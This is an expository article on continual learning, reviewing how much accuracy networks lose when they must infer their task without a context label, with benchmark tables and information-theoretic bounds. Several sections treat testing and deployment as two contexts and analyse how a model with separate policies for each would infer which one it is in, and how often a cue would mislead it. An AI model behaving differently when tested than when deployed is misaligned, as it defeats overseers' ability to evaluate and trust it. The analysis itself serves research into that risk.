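# The cost of inferring which task a neural network faces when no context label is given

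## What changes when a network must work out its task for itself?

Continual learning is the study of how a neural network can learn one thing after another and keep what it learned before. This is difficult because the network stores everything it learns in one shared set of numerical weights. Training on new material changes those weights, which usually makes the network worse at the old material. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 and chose the word "catastrophic" because their networks forgot so much more than people do, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). In 1986, Hinton and colleagues had supposed that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples arrive mixed together, so lack of capacity is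 not the cause. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that mixing the examples lets training optimise the weights for both tasks at once.

Besides avoiding forgetting, a network that has learned several tasks may have to work out which one applies to a new input. Some experiments provide a label identifying the task and others don't, often with identical data. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) found that this difference strongly influences results, and they pointed to methods that do well in one paper and fail dramatically in another.

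The word "task" has several meanings in this literature. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) recommends using "context" for the underlying distribution from which an input comes. A context label is an explicit signal of which context the network is in.

### One dataset, three problems

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias write every example as an input x, an answer y that makes sense within its context, and a context label c. They use X, Y and C for the sets of possible inputs, answers and contexts, and define three scenarios by the function the network has to learn.

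Their running example is Split MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs, for example 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network trains on one pair at a time and never returns to an earlier one. At test time, researchers can ask the network any of three questions about the same images.

| Scenario | Function to learn | Question about an image of a 2 | Success rate of blind guessing |
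|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental learning | X × C → Y | This comes from the pair 2 and 3. Which is it? | 50% |
| Domain-incremental learning | X → Y | Is this digit even or odd? | 50% |
| Class-incremental learning | X → C × Y | Which of the ten digits is this? | 10% |

In task-incremental learning, the context label is part of the input. Each context usually has its own output units, and the label is used to switch off all the others. If each context contains two of the ten digits, the network divides its probability between those two and assigns zero to the other eight. Suppose the context contains 2 and 3, and an image of a 2 produces the highest score for 7, the next highest for 2 and a low one for 3. With the label, the network correctly answers 2 because the unit for 7 is switched off, but without it, the same weights and scores give the wrong answer, 7.

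In domain-incremental learning, the network gets no context label, but the possible outputs are the same in every context. A 0 and a 2 now both belong to the class of even digits, and the network never has to identify which pair an image came from. It may still have to handle contexts that look very different, as when it learns to drive in changing weather.

Class-incremental learning also drops the context label, and here the answer includes the context. Most networks go straight from the image to one of ten digits without reporting the context separately, but naming the digit also identifies the pair it belongs to. The network therefore has to do both task prediction, which means working out the context from the input, and within-task prediction, which means choosing the right answer once the context is known. Sequential training makes task prediction difficult. The network practises telling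 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, but no training batch contains both a 1 and a 2, so nothing pushes the weights towards a boundary between them.

Task-incremental learning doesn't strictly require an explicit label. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias also count cases in which the contexts are plainly distinguishable, such as learning the piano and then the violin. The context must always be clear, but a distinctive enough input can make it clear without a label.

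### Missing at test time, or missing in training too

The three scenarios specify what the network receives at test time but not what it received in training, and the two are easy to confuse. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, separate them by classifying whether a network can have the context label in both phases, in training only, or in neither. When the network has the label in training only, they also distinguish contexts that share outputs from contexts that don't. For example, suppose five contexts each contain images of the ten digits, scrambled differently in each context. A network with shared outputs picks among 10 answers, while one that must also identify the scramble picks among 50.

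They set aside the remaining combination, in which the network gets a label at test time but not in training, because the network can't use a label it has never learned to connect with anything. They also rule out class-incremental learning without context labels in training, reasoning that the first appearance of an unfamiliar class already shows that the context is new.

In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, the label was available throughout training, even in runs that withheld it at test time. This measures the label's effect more cleanly than withholding it during training too, because the networks tested with and without it had the same chance to learn. Learning from a stream with no marked task boundaries is a harder problem with a separate literature.

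### A gate that runs on the label

Context-dependent gating makes more extensive use of a context label than switching off output units does. It switches on a different subset of units throughout the network for each context, so that the contexts interfere less. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) tried a very simple version, with random subsets, in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*.

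The main test was permuted MNIST, in which each context rearranges the 784 pixels of the ordinary digit images according to one fixed random scramble, while the ten possible answers stay the same. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units each and was trained on 100 scrambles in sequence. For each scramble, the procedure picked 80% of the hidden units at random and set their activity to zero, leaving a subnetwork of 400 units in each layer to be trained. This choice of units, known as a mask, was not learned. It stayed fixed for that scramble, and the next scramble got a new one. At test time, a signal from outside the network identified the scramble and so determined the mask, and the image passed through the same units that had been trained on that scramble.

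Random masks of this size overlap very little. Two contexts share on average 80 of the 2,000 units in a layer and about 6,400 of the four million connections between the two hidden layers.

Masse and colleagues combined the gate with synaptic stabilisation, a family of methods that slow changes to the weights earlier tasks depend on. Stabilisation adds a penalty to the training objective, essentially the sum over all weights of Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier tasks and Ωᵢ estimates how important that weight is to them. They used two versions, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), which differ in how they estimate Ωᵢ. For comparison, they also tried feeding the context label into the hidden layers as an extra input, and splitting the network into five separate subnetworks, with the label selecting which one to use. The table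 gives mean accuracy over all 100 scrambles, in per cent. A network that learns a single scramble reaches 98.5.

| Network | Context label | No stabilisation | With EWC | With SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | withheld | 19.1 | 70.8 | 82.3 |
| Label as an extra input | supplied | – | 87.3 | 89.6 |
| Five subnetworks and label input | supplied | – | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Random gating | supplied | 61.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |

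Gating alone does worse than either form of stabilisation alone, a result that the review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes as surprising. It is less surprising given how rarely the masks leave each connection active. A given connection between the hidden layers is active in 4% of contexts, and one from the pixels to the first hidden layer in 20%. Over 100 contexts, these connections are trained about 4 and 20 times respectively, and each round can overwrite the last. After only ten contexts, the averages are 0.4 and 2, and gating alone still scored 97.1% at that point.

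Stabilisation has the opposite weakness, because importance estimates build up from task to task until the weights can hardly move, and accuracy on each new scramble suffers. The gate reduces this problem by keeping most weights out of any one task. Masse and colleagues found that the average importance of first-layer weights was 0.793 with SI alone and 0.216 with SI and gating. While the network learned the hundredth scramble, the weights between its hidden layers moved a distance of 8.54 with the gate and 1.26 without it. Over 500 scrambles, accuracy was 90.7% with SI and gating, compared with 54.9% for SI alone.

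The ordinary networks in the top row never received the label, so the gate's lead over them reflects both a better architecture and more information. The middle rows help to separate these two advantages. With SI, the label improved performance by 7.3 percentage points as an extra input and by 13.1 points as the switch for a gate. The drop in performance without the label therefore depends on the method, even on the same data, and is larger for methods that make better use of the label when they have it.

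Results were similar on harder material. Masse and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 photograph classes into 100 contexts of ten. All contexts shared the same ten output units, so each unit could stand for a different object in every context. Accuracy with SI alone was 12.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Adding the context label as an input raised accuracy to 42.7%, and combining gating with SI raised it to 50.7%, against a ceiling of 56.5% for this architecture.

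### Something has to choose the mask

Without a context label, the gated network's accuracy is undefined, because the procedure must apply one of 100 masks before the image can pass through and has no way to choose one. A random choice would be right one time in a hundred. A wrong mask activates 400 units per layer, of which only about 80 belong to the right mask, and the resulting subnetwork has learned a different scramble. Its answers would probably be close to guesses.

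For this reason van de Ven and Tolias restrict gating to task-incremental learning by design. EWC and SI are not restricted in this way because they always run the whole network and so have nothing to select, though this has other drawbacks. Masse and colleagues write that a full solution needs algorithms that identify the current context, compare it with earlier ones and set the gate accordingly, and that their method "clearly lacks this capability". A model of human learning in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* lacks it too. Hand-set connections allocated different hidden units to two tasks, and the network stopped forgetting the first task, but dedicated input units signalled the current task.

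In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues give a good reason to think the selector is more than a small part that can be added later. Recognising a context means telling apart categories that never appeared together in training, which is again class-incremental learning. The gate solves the interference between contexts but leaves the hardest part of the original problem to the selector that chooses the mask.

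That piece is harder when the input reveals less about the task. In permuted MNIST, every image carries evidence of its scramble, since strokes fall in characteristic places. By contrast, Masse and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which processes inputs over time, on 20 tasks borrowed from neuroscience, some of which can share the same input. The Go task requires moving in the direction of a moving pattern, and the Anti-Go task requires moving in the opposite direction. When the stimulus is identical in both, no selector can recover the task from it, and the network needs the label or some other cue from the surroundings. When trained with SI and gating and given the label, the network averaged 98.2% over the 20 tasks.

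### Separating the sources of loss

Poor performance without a label can come from forgetting, bad selection or both, so researchers use reference conditions to tell them apart. One is joint training, in which the network trains on all contexts at once and so cannot forget earlier ones while learning later ones. Joint training usually serves as the upper target for a continual-learning method, but it can also rule out forgetting as the cause if a jointly trained network still does worse without the label than with it.

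In an oracle test, the experimenter gives the true context label to a system that would otherwise have to infer it. The gap between the oracle score and the ordinary score measures how much the system loses by choosing the wrong context.

Selectors also need to be evaluated separately. The usual measure for a detector that separates two kinds of input is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only ranking. A detector still needs a threshold to select anything, and a badly placed threshold can lead to poor selections even when the AUROC is high.

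### Tests and deployment as two contexts

The same problem arises in AI safety. Developers test a model before release and use its behavior in the tests to predict its behavior in deployment. A model with one policy for tests and another for deployment would compute a function of the form X × C → Y, in the notation above, with just two contexts, and it would need a selector as much as the gated network does. It would get no context label. If a single cue marked deployment with near certainty, the model would be in the easier setting of task-incremental learning. If it had only scattered hints, each of which could also occur in a realistic test, it would have to infer the context and would sometimes get it wrong, using the deployment policy in a test or the test policy in deployment. How often that happens, and how much the second policy loses as a result, depends on the size of the drop in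 performance that continual-learning researchers have been measuring on digits and photographs.

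## How much accuracy is lost when the label is withheld?

Withholding the context label cut the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation from 76.34% to 8.24% on Split CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs. A method that replays stored images lost a little over half as many percentage points. A network trained on all the data at once, which had nothing to forget, still lost 29 points. These figures come from a 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, who tested twelve methods on Split CIFAR-100 and the easier Split MNIST, keeping the networks and training procedures as similar as they could.

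CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. For each run, the researchers randomly divided the classes into ten contexts of ten. Their network had five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by two layers of 2,000 units. They first trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten other classes, then froze them, so only the later layers changed as the network learned each context. For Split MNIST, they randomly paired the digits and used a plain network with two hidden layers of 400 units. They ran each experiment 10 times on CIFAR-100 and 20 times on MNIST.

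The output units matched the scenario during both training and testing, so each network was trained for the condition in which it was tested. This is fairer to the unlabelled condition than training a network with the label and then removing the label for the test.

EWC and SI protect important weights. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead keeps a copy of the old network, runs it on images from the new context, and trains the updated network to keep giving similar responses. Experience replay stores 100 images per class and mixes them into later training. A-GEM stores the same number but uses them only to alter any weight update that would increase the error on them. Brain-inspired replay trains the network to generate substitutes for old data. The generative classifier learns a separate model of each class and picks the class whose model gives the image the highest probability. The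 table gives mean final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MNIST: task | MNIST: domain | MNIST: class | CIFAR-100: task | CIFAR-100: domain | CIFAR-100: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |
| Separate networks | 99.57 | – | – | 76.83 | – | – |
| Random gating | 99.10 | – | – | 69.86 | – | – |
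| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| SI | 99.20 | 66.94 | 21.20 | 74.84 | 22.58 | 8.10 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| A-GEM | 98.54 | 87.67 | 65.10 | 73.30 | 20.51 | 20.38 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 99.61 | 97.26 | 94.41 | 79.14 | 30.26 | 25.81 |
| Experience replay | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.82 | – | – | 46.83 |

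With the label, a simple way to avoid forgetting is to divide the units among the contexts and train a small separate network for each. This scored 76.83% on CIFAR-100, and only LwF and brain-inspired replay beat it. Like gating, it has no score without the label, because nothing selects which part to run. One could run all ten networks and take the most confident answer, but the ten confidence scores may not be comparable because, as *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out, training on one context doesn't directly constrain how a network's outputs respond to images from another.

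### The harder question and the order of training

On CIFAR-100, joint training's accuracy falls from 78.78% to 49.78% when the label is withheld. Joint training rules out forgetting, so the drop occurs because the network must choose among 100 classes instead of 10.

Methods that learn tasks in sequence lose more than joint training does. On CIFAR-100, EWC lost 68.10 points, 39.10 more than the 29.00 lost under joint training. It trailed joint training by 2.44 points with the label and by 41.54 without it. The next table shows how much more several methods lost than joint training, in percentage points.

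| Method | MNIST: total cost of missing label | MNIST: part due to sequential learning | CIFAR-100: total cost of missing label | CIFAR-100: part due to sequential learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.50 | 0 | 29.00 | 0 |
| EWC | 78.42 | 76.92 | 68.10 | 39.10 |
| LwF | 77.71 | 76.21 | 53.02 | 24.02 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 5.20 | 3.70 | 53.33 | 24.33 |
| Experience replay | 10.19 | 8.69 | 38.86 | 9.86 |

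This split only accounts for the loss, and its two parts aren't independent. EWC appears to lose less accuracy to sequential learning on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST, but only because answering the harder question without the label has already removed much of the accuracy it could lose. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 8.24%, so it could not have dropped much further.

The loss under joint training depends on how closely classes in different contexts resemble each other. On MNIST it was only 1.5 points, since telling a 1 from a 2 is about as easy as telling a 0 from a 1. CIFAR-100 has many classes that look alike at 32 × 32 pixels, including five kinds of tree. When the researchers divide the classes at random, any two, such as oak and maple, have a 10 in 11 chance of landing in different contexts. When they do, the label rules one of them out. Without the label, the network has to tell an oak from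 a maple to identify the context, because the ten classes in a context have nothing else in common.

Permuted MNIST is the opposite case, since the scramble leaves traces in every image. Van de Ven and Tolias ran it with ten scrambles and, in the class-incremental version, asked for both the digit and the scramble. Joint training scored 97.68% with the label and 97.59% without it, a loss of only 0.09 percentage points. EWC, which trains on the scrambles one after another, still fell from 94.74% to 25.04%. Sequential training can therefore fail to teach a network to distinguish contexts even when they are very easy to tell apart.

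Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this failure. Van de Ven and Tolias searched over many penalty strengths for EWC and SI and used the test images to pick the best, which if anything favours these methods. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, later obtained much the same figures on CIFAR-100 without the label, 54.08% for joint training and 8.41% for EWC. They followed a set-up from van de Ven's earlier work, so this checks the numbers more than the design.

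### Classes that never meet in training

Khademi Nori and Kim treat a classifier for N classes as N(N − 1)/2 two-way classifiers, one for each pair of classes. If a network learns 100 classes in sequence, as ten contexts of ten classes, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs fall within a single context, and the network never sees the two classes in any of the other 4,500 pairs together. The researchers call the resulting failure task confusion and argue that it isn't forgetting, because the network never learned to tell those classes apart.

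Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, show how this happens with four data points. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each of a point's two coordinates by the class's matching weight and adds the results. It then picks the class with the highest score. In the first context, it learns weights (−1, 0) for class 0 and (1, 0) for class 1. Lesort and colleagues then freeze these weights, which is the strongest protection any penalty could provide. In the second context, the classifier learns (1, 2) for class 2 and (−1, 3) for class 3.

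| Point | True class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Answer with label | Answer without label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Lesort and colleagues work out the error on the first point. Calculating the other scores shows that the classifier gets all four points right with the label and all four wrong without it, even though it has forgotten nothing. The same classifier could get all four right without the label if each class had weights of equal length pointing towards its own data point. Finding such weights requires comparing scores across contexts, but the first point is no longer available when the classifier starts learning class 3.

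A penalty on changing old weights preserves the relative scores of 0 and 1 but provides no information about how an image of a 0 will score on the output for 3, so the output for 0 will score higher than the output for 3 only by luck.

The same gap can affect the features the network extracts from an image. In another example from Lesort and colleagues, a network first learns to tell white cats from black cats and then white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough in both contexts, so the network never has to learn features that separate cats from dogs. It answers perfectly when given the label, but without it the output layer may receive the same features for a white cat and a white dog.

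### Bias towards the latest context

Some of the loss comes from a bias towards recent contexts, which is easier to repair. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) distinguishes this bias from confusion between contexts. Outputs learned at different times may not be on comparable scales, and the newest classes usually get the highest scores. The unprotected network's 19.89% on Split MNIST is consistent with this bias, since a network that only ever answered with one of the latest two digits, and identified those two correctly, would score 20%.

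Picking a pair at random and then answering perfectly would also give 20%, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the score alone. Khademi Nori and Kim hypothesise that methods which only protect old knowledge can never exceed 100/T per cent accuracy, where T is the number of contexts. This is wrong as a strict limit, because with ten contexts it would be 10%, yet LwF reached 25.57% on CIFAR-100 and EWC reached 25.04% on permuted MNIST. Khademi Nori and Kim also mention published results above the limit that they cannot explain.

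*What Must Replay Preserve?* (2026) offers a way to measure the repairable part of the loss. For any network with fixed weights, withholding the label lowers accuracy by the share of images that the network classifies correctly within their own context but otherwise assigns to a class from another context. Adding a constant to all the scores of one context changes the balance between contexts without changing any ranking within them, so any accuracy this restores had been lost to bias.

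In the four-point example, such a correction recovers at most two answers. Subtracting more than 3 from the scores for classes 2 and 3 fixes the first two points, while adding more than 6 to those scores fixes the last two. Results on real images look similar. Khademi Nori and Kim tested four bias-correction methods on CIFAR-100, and the best reached 23.35% accuracy, compared with 8.41% for EWC and 54.08% for joint training.

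### Why replay helps

Replay puts old and new classes in the same training batch, so the network can compare them directly. Without the label, experience replay that stored a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images came within 12.21 points of joint training, compared with 41.54 for EWC. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, found that replaying one generated image for every 128 new ones was enough to beat every method without replay on class-incremental Split MNIST.

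Storing images is not enough if training uses them poorly. A-GEM stored as many images as experience replay, but without the label it scored 20.38% on CIFAR-100, while experience replay scored 37.57%. This is probably because A-GEM only stops the error on old images from rising. To learn a new boundary between contexts, the network must reduce that error, which experience replay trains it to do directly.

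The accuracy of generated replay depends on what the generator can produce. A version that generates whole images scored 90.35% on class-incremental Split MNIST but only 9.67% on CIFAR-100, where realistic images are much harder to make. Brain-inspired replay, which generates internal features of the photographs instead of whole images, reached 25.81% on CIFAR-100.

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that without replay, classes have to be compared at test time. Their generative classifier does this with 100 models, each trained on a single class so that later classes cannot overwrite it. At test time, all 100 estimate the probability of the same image. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's accuracy was within 2.95 points of joint training. The pre-trained features may have contributed a good deal to this result, and performance elsewhere varies. Khademi Nori and Kim argue that models of this kind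 can in theory avoid task confusion entirely, but on CIFAR-10 their generative classifier scored 56.02%, compared with 82.07% for joint training.

To study how much of replay's benefit comes from better features and how much from a better output layer, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, trained two versions of a replay network on CIFAR-100 split into ten contexts. The first learned its features by comparing all classes seen so far, and the second by comparing only classes within the same context. Both then adjusted their output layers on a balanced set from all contexts. With every old image available, the first version scored 66.8% and the second 56.6%, so an output layer trained across contexts can classify many images correctly even when the features were never trained to separate classes from different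 contexts.

Reducing the memory to 20 images per class lowered the scores more, to 40.6% and 34.8%. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues think the missing transfer of knowledge between contexts explains much of this. They rule out forgetting as the main cause because the usual measure of it is misleading here. It compares accuracy on an early context just after learning with accuracy at the end, when the number of possible answers has grown from 10 to 100. By this measure, forgetting in the first version with 20 stored images per class was 28.8 points, but it fell to 0.4 points when they kept the set of possible answers the same at both times.

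### When the context need not be reported

On CIFAR-100, withholding the label reduced accuracy slightly more in domain-incremental learning than in class-incremental learning, even though domain-incremental learning never requires the network to identify the context. Joint training scored 46.85% in the domain-incremental setting, which is 31.93 points below its result with the label and 2.93 points below its class-incremental result.

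Not having to report the context makes the task almost no easier, because all ten contexts share the same ten output units. The first unit stands for the first class of every context, and those ten classes are unrelated, so the same unit might have to respond to a maple, a clock and a shark. To choose the right unit, the network has to recognise the class, or at least enough of it to work out which meaning applies.

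A rough calculation suggests that sharing outputs makes learning harder. Suppose the class-incremental network still chooses among all 100 classes, but we score only the position of the chosen class within its context. The 49.78% of answers that were correct would still be correct, and about one in eleven of the wrong answers would have the right position by chance, for a total of about 54%. The network trained on the ten shared outputs scored lower than this, perhaps because its training labels did not distinguish a maple from a clock.

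Permuted MNIST has shared outputs too, but the output for 7 means 7 under every scramble. Joint training scored 97.59% in the domain-incremental version, while EWC scored 94.74% with the label and 94.31% without it. The difference for EWC is small partly because the networks given the label used it only to choose output units. When van de Ven and Tolias also used it to gate the hidden layers, EWC rose to 96.94%.

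A model with one policy for tests and another for deployment would be more like the CIFAR-100 case, because the same request could call for different actions depending on the context.

### How far these numbers carry

The 2022 figures come from a controlled comparison on small networks, and larger pre-trained models now do far better on the same photographs. *MoTE* (2025) reports a system that identifies the correct context for 89.14% of CIFAR-100 test images and 60.43% of images in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs selected because they mislead classifiers. Better features make contexts easier to tell apart, but the difficulty still depends heavily on the images.

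The loss also depends on the number of contexts. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) describes a method that learns without class labels, and the gap between its accuracy with and without the context label grows as contexts are added. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy starts at about 93% with the context label and 90% without it. After five contexts, it is 85–90% with the label and 55–60% without it. Distinguishing test from deployment involves only two contexts, so a loss measured over ten or twenty is a poor guide to the loss in that case.

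These benchmarks also simplify the problem of inference. Every context is equally common at test time, whereas a real system may rarely encounter one of them. The network infers the context from each image alone and cannot combine evidence across a series of inputs from the same context. All mistakes count equally, although using the wrong policy might be harmless in one context and serious in the other. Because the researchers split the classes at random, the CIFAR-100 contexts have no distinctive background, style or setting that could help identify them.

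## What must the missing label cost in theory?

The losses measured on digits and photographs include both what the networks failed to learn and what no network could have worked out from the image. Probability theory can separate the two. It also gives a lower limit on the loss caused by the missing label, which is zero in some situations.

### Log losses that add up

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, start from the product rule of probability. For an input x, the probability that a model assigns to class j of context k is

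P(context k, class j | x) = P(class j | context k, x) × P(context k | x).

The factor for the class is called within-task prediction, and the factor for the context is called task prediction. Suppose a network sees an image of a 2. It assigns a probability of 70% to the context with the digits 2 and 3 and, within that context, 80% to the 2. Its probability for the correct answer is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

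Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Most classifiers learn by minimising it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the network's loss in bits (logarithms to base 2) is 0.322 for within-task prediction plus 0.515 for task prediction, or 0.837 in total. With the context label, its loss would be only 0.322. For a given model, the missing label therefore increases log loss by exactly the task-prediction loss.

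Accuracy doesn't split this neatly, because a network can pick the correct digit while giving the wrong pair more probability. Suppose it gives 45% to the correct pair, all of it on the correct digit, and 55% to another pair, divided equally between that pair's two digits. Each of those two digits gets 27.5%, so the network still answers correctly.

Kim and colleagues prove four theorems about log loss:

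1. If the within-task loss is at most ε and the task-prediction loss at most δ, the total loss is at most ε + δ. (Their proof shows that the two losses add up exactly.)
2. Good task prediction implies good out-of-distribution detection for every context, and good detection for every context implies good task prediction.
3. Good within-task prediction and good detection are therefore together enough for a low total loss.
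4. A total loss of at most η implies a within-task predictor, a task predictor and a detector for each context whose losses are also at most η.

The fourth holds because log losses can't be negative, so neither part can exceed the total. It applies even to a network that maps images to digits without computing the context as a separate step, because that network still gives each context a probability, which is the sum of its probabilities for the classes in that context.

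The link to detection takes a little more work. Imagine one detector per context, each giving the probability that an input belongs to its own context. A task predictor already supplies such detectors, since its probability for context k can serve as detector k's score. To go the other way, divide each detector's score by the sum of all the scores. If detector k has a loss of at most δₖ, in natural logarithms, and the input comes from context c, Kim and colleagues show that the task-prediction loss is at most

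e^δ꜀ × Σₖ (1 − e^−δₖ).

This goes to zero as the detectors become perfect, but the sum runs over every context, so small errors add up. Suppose each of ten detectors assigns 90% probability to the correct answer for an image. The correct context scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8, so the correct context gets only 50% of the total. It would get 90% with two contexts and about 8% with a hundred.

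An ordinary detector may also be the wrong tool because it treats everything outside its own context as unknown. A network trained on several contexts has learned a lot about the alternatives and may have stored examples of them. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue for using this information in a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the input is under one context with how probable it is under the alternatives.

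### What the theorems assume

The four theorems describe a trained model, whatever method produced it. Kim and colleagues state explicitly that the theorems identify what a good model must achieve, not how to achieve it. Their experiments pair existing detectors with existing methods for learning without forgetting. The four-point example from Lesort and colleagues shows how much the theorems leave open, since that classifier had perfect within-task accuracy but its training never compared the contexts.

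In a follow-up paper, *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) prove that class-incremental learning is learnable if out-of-distribution detection is learnable and the network forgets nothing. "Learnable" means that, with enough data, the expected error approaches the lowest that the chosen family of models can reach. They also prove that a model can do well on every context separately and still fail on the contexts combined. The learnability result covers training with clear boundaries between contexts. Because it describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, it doesn't tell us how well a network will do with 500 images per class.

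Both papers assume that the contexts have disjoint domains, so no input can occur in more than one. This is reasonable for pairs of digits. When a class appears in two datasets, such as one of dogs, cats and tigers followed by one of dogs, computers and cars, the 2022 paper assigns dogs to the first context and treats the later dog pictures as extra training data for it. That works because the correct answer for a dog is "dog" in both contexts. It doesn't work for the Go and Anti-Go tasks, in which the same moving pattern requires opposite movements, or for a request that a model could receive in both testing and deployment but should treat differently in each.

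The product rule still holds under such overlap, provided the system has to report the context as well as the answer, but the lowest achievable loss changes. When the domains are disjoint, the input determines the context, so an ideal model would have no task-prediction loss, and any loss from the missing label reflects a shortcoming of the model. Even an ideal model would have some of this loss when the domains overlap.

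CIFAR-100 is probably close to the disjoint case. Joint training lost 29 percentage points there without the label, but the newer MoTE system identified the correct context for 89.14% of test images. If its contexts are comparable, the images themselves can explain at most about 11 of those 29 points, and the rest came from the limits of a small network.

### The least that a missing label can cost

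To allow for overlap, we treat the input X, the context T and the correct action Y as random variables. The conditional entropy H(T|X) is the average uncertainty about the context that remains after seeing the input. It is also the lowest average log loss any predictor of T can achieve from X, which it does by reporting the true probabilities of T given X.

In the first case, the system must report both the context T and the action Y. Without the label, the lowest possible log loss is H(T,Y|X), which equals H(T|X) + H(Y|X,T). With the label, it is H(Y|X,T). The missing label therefore raises the lowest possible log loss by H(T|X).

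If only the action matters, the lowest possible loss is H(Y|X) without the label and H(Y|X,T) with it. The difference is the conditional mutual information, **I(Y;T|X)**, which measures how much information the context adds about the correct action once the input is known. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, also define the value of extra information as the reduction in the lowest achievable loss. They require only that re-encoding the outcome without discarding anything relevant must not make the extra information look more valuable. They prove that with three or more possible outcomes, mutual information is the only such measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. With only two outcomes, such as complying and refusing, other measures meet it too, which is a good reason to report accuracy alongside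 bits.

The two costs are related by

I(Y;T|X) = H(T|X) − H(T|X,Y).

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the context that would remain after seeing the correct action. It doesn't add to the cost for a system that only has to act, because resolving it wouldn't change what the system should do. The cost is therefore zero wherever the input reveals the context or the policies agree. The table gives examples for two equally likely contexts.

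| Situation | Cost if the context must be reported | Cost if only the action matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input reveals the context | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Input gives no clue, policies agree | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Input gives no clue, one policy refuses 60% of the time and the other 40% | 1 bit | 0.029 bits |
| Input gives no clue, policies always differ (Go and Anti-Go) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Both formulas compare the best possible use of the input alone with the best possible use of the input and the label. When the label is removed, real networks can lose more or less than the formulas predict. A network that made poor use of the label loses less, as with the networks of Masse and colleagues that received it only as an extra input. Sequential training makes a network lose more, as when EWC lost most of its accuracy on permuted MNIST although joint training lost almost none.

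### A cue that is right nine times in ten

Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and each has a policy that assigns one action to every input. The policies differ on 5% of inputs. Every input also carries a cue that indicates the correct context 90% of the time, regardless of the context or the kind of input.

After seeing the cue, the best estimate is 90% for one context and 10% for the other. The remaining uncertainty is

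−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

A system that had to name the context would lack 0.469 bits of information on every input and would name the wrong context 10% of the time. A system that just has to act needs that information only on the 5% of inputs where the policies differ, so it lacks an average of 0.05 × 0.469, or about 0.023 bits per input. If it always follows the cue, it takes the wrong action on 10% of those inputs, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 99.5%.

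The same calculation for other cues gives:

| Cue is right | Extra log loss where policies differ | Average extra log loss | Accuracy lost where policies differ | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 1.000 bits | 0.050 bits | 50 points | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 0.811 bits | 0.041 bits | 25 points | 1.25 points |
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.023 bits | 10 points | 0.5 points |
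| 99% | 0.081 bits | 0.004 bits | 1 point | 0.05 points |

Even a useless cue lowers average accuracy by only 2.5 points, because the policies choose the same action for almost every input. But all the errors fall on the inputs where the policies differ. The columns for those inputs are more relevant to a reader who cares mainly about them, and there a 90% cue still leads to one wrong action in ten.

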